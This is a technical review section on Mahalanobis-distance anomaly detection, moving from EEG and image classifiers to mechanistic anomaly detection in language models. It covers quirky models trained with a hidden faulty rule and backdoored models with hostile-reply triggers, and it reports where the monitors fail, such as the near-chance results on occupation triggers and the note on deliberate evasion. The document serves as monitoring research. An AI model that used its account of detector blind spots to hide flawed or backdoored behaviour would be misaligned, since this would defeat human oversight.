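Suppose that a class has $d$ Gaussian features, and that filtering multiplies every deviation from the class average by $s$ and shifts that average by a Mahalanobis distance $m$. The average squared distance from the original class mean changes from $d$ to

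$$s^2d+m^2,$$

which is smaller whenever $m^2<(1-s^2)d$. With 64 features and no shift of the average, $s=0.95$ gives an AUROC of about 34%, and $s=0.9$ gives about 20%. A contraction of 5% to 10% is therefore enough to produce results like those for the filtered recordings. It would shorten the residuals too, so a residual test would fail in the same way.

A lower limit on the distance could flag features that are unusually close to the mean. Bomatter and Gouk did not try this for the Mahalanobis distance, but they applied the same idea to the likelihood from a generative model, which learns the distribution of the recordings themselves. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 1.6% on TUAB recordings without activity above 15 Hz, because the model assigned the smoothed signals unusually high likelihoods. Measuring how far the likelihood was from its usual value, in either direction, raised the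 AUROC to 97.5%. With activity below 8 Hz removed, the same change raised it only from 36.7% to 54.6%.

### The objection that feature tests answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such failures are unavoidable when a detector relies on a classifier trained only on familiar data. A distance test shows whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, which is not the same as whether the input came from another distribution. Training gives the classifier no reason to make the two agree.

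In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. Its training did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7% for detecting the dogs as novel.

Li and colleagues tested whether the features or the distance was at fault by training a linear classifier on both familiar and novel features from four ImageNet networks. Even with examples of the novel inputs, which a real detector would not have, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder novel datasets from the familiar data. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a linear classifier can miss differences that a distance detects. For example, if novel features surrounded the familiar ones, no flat boundary would separate them, but the Mahalanobis distance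 could.

Their second argument is that useful features can be present but hard to pick out. They applied PCA to the features of familiar and novel inputs together and kept whichever number of directions between 32 and 256 gave the best result. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one novel collection made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what novel inputs to expect.

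The EEG study supports the distinction between novelty and uncertainty about the label. Bomatter and Gouk mixed ordinary TUAB recordings with versions sampled at 200 Hz, which cut the classifier's accuracy from 80.5% to 67.5%. Rejecting the least confident predictions raised accuracy only to 69.3%. They also used their own detector, based on a generative model, and rejecting the recordings it flagged as novel raised accuracy to 80.7%, but the system then classified only half the cases. On ordinary recordings alone, rejecting unconfident predictions was more useful than rejecting recordings flagged as novel.

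That comparison is stronger evidence against confidence scores than against distances. The Mahalanobis distance detected changes of reference electrode without any examples of them, so a classifier's features can reveal some kinds of novelty that it was not trained to detect.

### What richer pretraining keeps

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that the features need not come from a narrow classifier. Pretraining on many kinds of image favors keeping features that a tissue classifier would discard. The clearest evidence comes from the frozen DINOv2 teacher. With its features, the Mahalanobis distance had an average false-alarm rate of 1.1% on images from other domains, compared with 22.5% for the ordinary ResNet-50s.

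The advantage depends on keeping those features frozen. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on each narrow dataset, the effective rank fell during training and the false-alarm rate rose to 22.3%. Teacher-guided training recovered only part of the frozen network's detection ability. Running the frozen network beside the classifier would keep the full benefit for far-novel inputs, but it would require running a second network.

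The results on held-out classes support Li and colleagues, since the frozen teacher had a false-alarm rate of 81.2%, compared with 68.3% for the fine-tuned version. Yang and colleagues' results for colon tissue suggest that the frozen teacher's features do contain the differences between classes, although they say otherwise. The AUROC for colon tissue averaged 28.6%, so the held-out tissue types usually lay closer to the class means than the familiar types did. The distance therefore ranks the two groups in the wrong order, which can happen only if their features differ. A classifier trained on both groups, as in the ImageNet experiment, would show how much of this difference a better score could use.

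Li and colleagues report that larger models and more data don't remove the mismatch either. Consistent with this, the pretrained ViT that did best on NINCO accepted nearly all the fur seals.

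## Language models tested by the distance of their activations

Developers train language models on so much varied text that it is hard to tell which inputs are novel to the models. Researchers who measure distances inside these models therefore often test whether the model is producing its answer in the usual way. The familiarity of a question doesn't determine the result, because a model can process an ordinary question unusually or an unfamiliar one normally.

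A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one vector of features per token. Papers on language models call these features activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 features per vector, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 vectors. One option is to keep only the vectors at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Prompts don't belong to a fixed list of classes, so a single Gaussian per layer has to describe all the familiar prompts. The detector computes one distance per layer and then combines the distances.

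In 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the task of mechanistic anomaly detection. A detector is given a trusted set of prompts on which people have checked that the model behaves normally. It should then flag any later answer that comes from a different internal process, without having seen examples of that process. This would help most with questions whose answers people can't check themselves.

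### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a test case by giving models a deliberate flaw. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight language models on each set, which produced 96 "quirky" models. If the prompt names Alice, the model answers correctly. If it names Bob, the model follows a faulty rule that still often gives the right answer. For a sum, Bob's rule is to answer "true" only if the first digit is one too high. For a product review, it is to look for any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

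The detector is fitted to Alice's prompts from the easiest quarter of each question set. It is then tested on distinguishing Bob's prompts from Alice's in the hardest quarter.

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe for each layer, a linear classifier that predicts from the activations whether Alice would call a statement true. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance from the probes' log-odds rather than from the raw activations. A model with 32 layers therefore has 32 features instead of thousands, which makes the covariance matrix easy to estimate. With probes trained on labelled answers, the distance had an average AUROC of 94%. With one common type of probe, AUROC was at least 94% on eight of the 11 sets they scored. On two of the other three, the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob.

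The probes' outputs suggest why this worked. Probes in the middle layers tended to give the correct answer even for Bob, while probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's actual output. When Bob's answer is wrong, the two groups can therefore differ, an unusual combination like the clogged filter's high pump speed and low flow.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simplified form of the relative Mahalanobis distance, whose correction uses the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The original form would give every prompt a score of zero here, because with only one class, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are identical. The simplified form lowered the average AUROC for all seven types of probe, by two to six percentage points.

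### A harder test with more names

In the 2023 work, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained the name Bob, so a detector could succeed just by responding to the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 that call for Alice's behaviour and 16 that call for Bob's. The trusted prompts use four of Alice's names, and the test prompts use twelve others from each group. With the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, this change made detection no better, and often much worse, on every task except modular addition.

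They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared many combinations of features and scores. The features included activations, attribution features and probe-shift features. Attribution features estimate how much the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if one attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) gave its average output instead of its actual one. Probe-shift features estimate how much worse a probe would perform after such replacements. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over tasks.

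| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 84.6% | 65.2% |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 85.2% | 73.7% |
| Activations | Quantum entropy | 93.6% | 79.1% |

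The local outlier factor beat the Mahalanobis distance in all six comparisons, which suggests that a single Gaussian describes the trusted prompts poorly. Johnston and colleagues also got poor results from the simplified relative distance in early experiments and dropped it.

Quantum entropy had an advantage over the other scores because it used the unlabelled test prompts, including Bob's. It rescales the activations so that the trusted prompts have a variance of 1 in every direction, finds the direction in which the test prompts vary most, and gives extra weight to deviations along that direction.

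Suppose there are 100 Gaussian directions and Bob's prompts are shifted by three standard deviations along one of them. The shift adds 9 to an average squared distance of 100, which already varies by about 14 from prompt to prompt, so the Mahalanobis distance detects Bob's prompts with an AUROC of only about 67%. The distance along the shifted direction alone has an AUROC of 97%, but that direction must first be found. If half the test prompts are Bob's, the variance along it is 3.25 instead of 1, which makes it stand out. If only 1% are Bob's, the variance is 1.09, and sampling error could easily hide the difference. Searching for directions with unusually high variance therefore suits a flaw that recurs often in collected data, but can't detect its first occurrence.

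Johnston and colleagues also scored the detectors separately on prompts where Alice and Bob give the same answer and prompts where their answers differ. If the detectors responded mainly to wrong answers, they would do better where the answers differ. The Mahalanobis distance on activations did slightly worse there, scoring 79.0% for Mistral and 71.2% for Llama, compared with 82.8% and 75.0% where the answers agree. It seems to respond to the persona in the prompt, whether or not the answer is wrong. That is closer to the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection, but a detector could also get the same scores by picking up whatever Bob's names have in common.

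### Success on arithmetic, failure elsewhere

Results differ sharply between tasks, which the averages do not show. The next table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on activations. The first two figures in each row are averages over single layers, and the last combines the layers' scores.

| Task | Bob's rule | Mistral | Llama | Llama, layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | First digit is one too high | 89.1% | 92.5% | 100.0% |
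| Multiplication | First digit is one too high | 85.7% | 93.6% | 100.0% |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | Longitude is above zero | 81.2% | 51.3% | 51.7% |
| Is the city's population above a given number? | Country is one of the ten most populous | 86.7% | 50.4% | 49.1% |
| Is the review positive? | Review contains a positive word | 59.7% | 53.2% | 54.1% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | Second sentence contains a negation | 54.9% | 52.5% | 53.2% |
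| Science questions | Answer appears in the passage | 46.4% | 41.9% | 36.5% |

Llama's overall 74.1% is the average of 99.3% on five arithmetic tasks and 48.9% on five others. On three of those others, the hemisphere, implication and science questions, Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little unusual behaviour to detect. Without those three, its average would be 85.7%. But Llama did learn Bob's rules for populations and reviews, and the distance performed close to chance on both.

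The science questions also show how a change in the questions can mislead the detector. Over 99% of the easy questions have the answer "true", and over 99% of the hard ones have the answer "false". Alice's hard prompts therefore differ from the trusted ones even though the model is behaving normally. Bob's rule may lead to "true" more often, which would make his prompts look more like the trusted set than Alice's do and could explain the AUROC of 36.5%.

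EleutherAI, which ran these experiments, called the Llama results discouraging in a progress report. Llama followed Bob's rules less confidently than Mistral did, but still clearly enough to matter, so a model can develop a serious flaw that these methods miss. The group then gave mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority.

The failures were closely related to how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations lay. EleutherAI measured this as

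$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma},$$

where the two means are those of the test prompts and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is their total variance. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. With equal numbers of prompts, these values mean that the gap between the two centres is about a tenth, or about a third, of a prompt's typical distance from its own centre. Llama had less separation than Mistral. However, calculating $S$ requires knowing which prompts are Bob's, so it can explain a failure but can't predict one.

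$S$ also weights all directions equally, so a shift along a low-variance direction can be large in Mahalanobis distance and still leave $S$ small. This may explain the three exceptions EleutherAI found, all in single layers of Mistral, where the distance worked fairly well despite low separation.

Llama is the more capable of the two models, so detection may get harder as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Johnston and colleagues note that in earlier work on harmful requests, anomalies were easier to detect in larger models.

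EleutherAI passed the activations through a normalising flow, an invertible network that maps them to a simple distribution, and measured the Mahalanobis distance on its output. The results were indistinguishable from those on raw activations, which the group found surprising. One possible explanation is that the flow was nearly linear over the range of these prompts. An invertible linear transformation does not change the Mahalanobis distance if the mean and covariance are refitted afterwards, so a nearly linear flow would leave it almost unchanged.

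### The distance without its low-variance directions

None of these studies tested the reconstruction residual together with the distance. EleutherAI came closest in an earlier progress report, which compared the Mahalanobis distance along only the top principal components with the distance over all directions. On Mistral, the restricted distance had an average AUROC of 79.6%, compared with 87.1% for the full distance. Johnston and colleagues list the restricted distance among their scores but give no result for it.

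The restricted distance ignores every deviation outside the principal subspace, so a prompt like point B above the plate would score zero. The drop of 7.5 percentage points suggests that the discarded directions contain useful information for Mistral, as they did for Kamoi and Kobayashi's image classifier. But the evidence is modest, because the full distance fell by almost as much between the progress report (87.1%) and the 2025 paper (81.6%).

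The drop also doesn't show how well a residual test would work, because $Q$ could miss a signal in the directions of least variance.

A shortage of trusted prompts would also affect a residual test on activations. Johnston and colleagues had few prompts relative to the number of features, and for one of their other scores they had to project the activations onto the directions in which the trusted set varies. With 1,000 trusted prompts and 4,096 features, for example, the set varies in at most 999 directions. If the principal subspace contained all of them, every trusted prompt would have a residual of zero, and almost any new prompt, including Alice's, would have a positive one. The limit on the residual would therefore have to come from held-out trusted prompts.

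Even that limit could be too strict for hard questions. In EleutherAI's plot of Mistral's activations at a middle layer on the population task, the first principal component separated Bob's prompts from Alice's, but the second also separated Alice's hard questions from her easy ones. A detector that rejects everything far from the easy questions would therefore reject many normal answers to hard ones. AUROC doesn't measure this problem, because it compares only hard prompts with each other and needs no limit.

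### Attribution instead of distance

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare losses instead of activations. Their method is unrelated to the attribution features above. They generate a sequence of 1,000 slightly altered versions of the model's weights and, for each version, record the model's loss on its original answer to the test prompt and to every trusted prompt. Losses on answers that rely on the same weights should rise and fall together, so they flag an answer as anomalous if its losses have a low average correlation with those of the trusted prompts.

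The tests used models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the prompt that makes the model give a fixed hostile reply. The simple trigger is a tag, and the complex one is a short biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. TED is a detector based on nearest neighbours at several layers, and the reconstruction score comes from a variational autoencoder with a code of 32 numbers.

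| Trigger and fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Reconstruction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, 1,024 | 77.9% | 83.4% | 77.0% | 54.4% | 99.9% |
| Tag, 4,096 | 94.3% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Occupation, 16,384 | 55.4% | 58.1% | 76.1% | 45.4% | 98.2% |

All the detectors do well on the tag once the model has learned it thoroughly. On the occupation trigger, the Mahalanobis distance and the reconstruction score are near chance, although the model almost always responds to the trigger. This is probably because the trusted prompts also contain biographies of people with many occupations, so activations already vary widely with occupation and one more occupation adds little to the distance.

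Keenan and colleagues did not combine the distance and reconstruction scores. Two weak tests can complement each other, as they did on points A, B and C, but there is less reason to expect a gain here because the Mahalanobis distance in the table already covers all directions.

Attribution takes about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, attribution takes 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector with a low threshold to flag suspicious prompts, then checking those with attribution. This works only for anomalies that the fast detector flags, and on the occupation trigger the Mahalanobis distance would have to flag most normal prompts to catch most of the triggered ones. Activation-based detectors can also fail when someone deliberately tries to evade them.

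### Scores from a sparse autoencoder

The closest method to a joint test on a language model uses a sparse autoencoder. Its code is longer than its input, unlike the codes of the autoencoders in earlier examples, and a penalty during training keeps most entries at zero for any given token. Individual entries often correspond to recognisable concepts.

EleutherAI used such codes as features on Llama. One score counted the entries that were active for a test prompt but never for a trusted one. Its average AUROC was 73.7%, almost the same as that of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The autoencoder also leaves a residual for every token, but the group did not compute a score from it.

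Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, do include the residual. For activations $x$, a code $z$ and a decoder $D$, their energy score is

$$F(x)=\frac{\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i},$$

where $s$ is the median squared residual on training data and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which entry $i$ is active. The second term replaces the in-subspace distance with a measure of rarity. An entry active on 1% of the training data has a weight of 4.6, one active on half has a weight of zero, and one active on 90% has a weight of −2.2.

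Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos to get text that was certainly novel to the model. With typos in half the words, the average energy rose from 527.9 to 568.7. They divide the residual by $s$ to put the two terms of the energy on a similar scale. As the formula stands, however, the residual term is only about 1 for a typical familiar token, so nearly all of the 527.9 would come from the other term.

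Suresh and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.09 in absolute value) between the energy scores and Mahalanobis distances of individual stories with typos in 20% of the words. On quirky models, Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the count of new code entries and the Mahalanobis distance, but they correlated the two detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because two detectors can succeed on the same tasks and still rank the texts within each task differently.

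Random noise would also be uncorrelated with the Mahalanobis distance, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the energy score complements it. To show that the energy score is useful, Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelt stories into ten equal groups by score, fine-tuned the model on each group and measured how well it then coped with typos. In all ten groups, the final loss was lower when the stories were sorted by energy than when they were sorted by Mahalanobis distance. This is puzzling if both scores sorted the same stories, because a score that puts the most useful stories in the top group should leave the least useful ones in the bottom group, where the loss should then be higher. Something besides the quality of the ranking, such as the variety of stories within each group, may have contributed.
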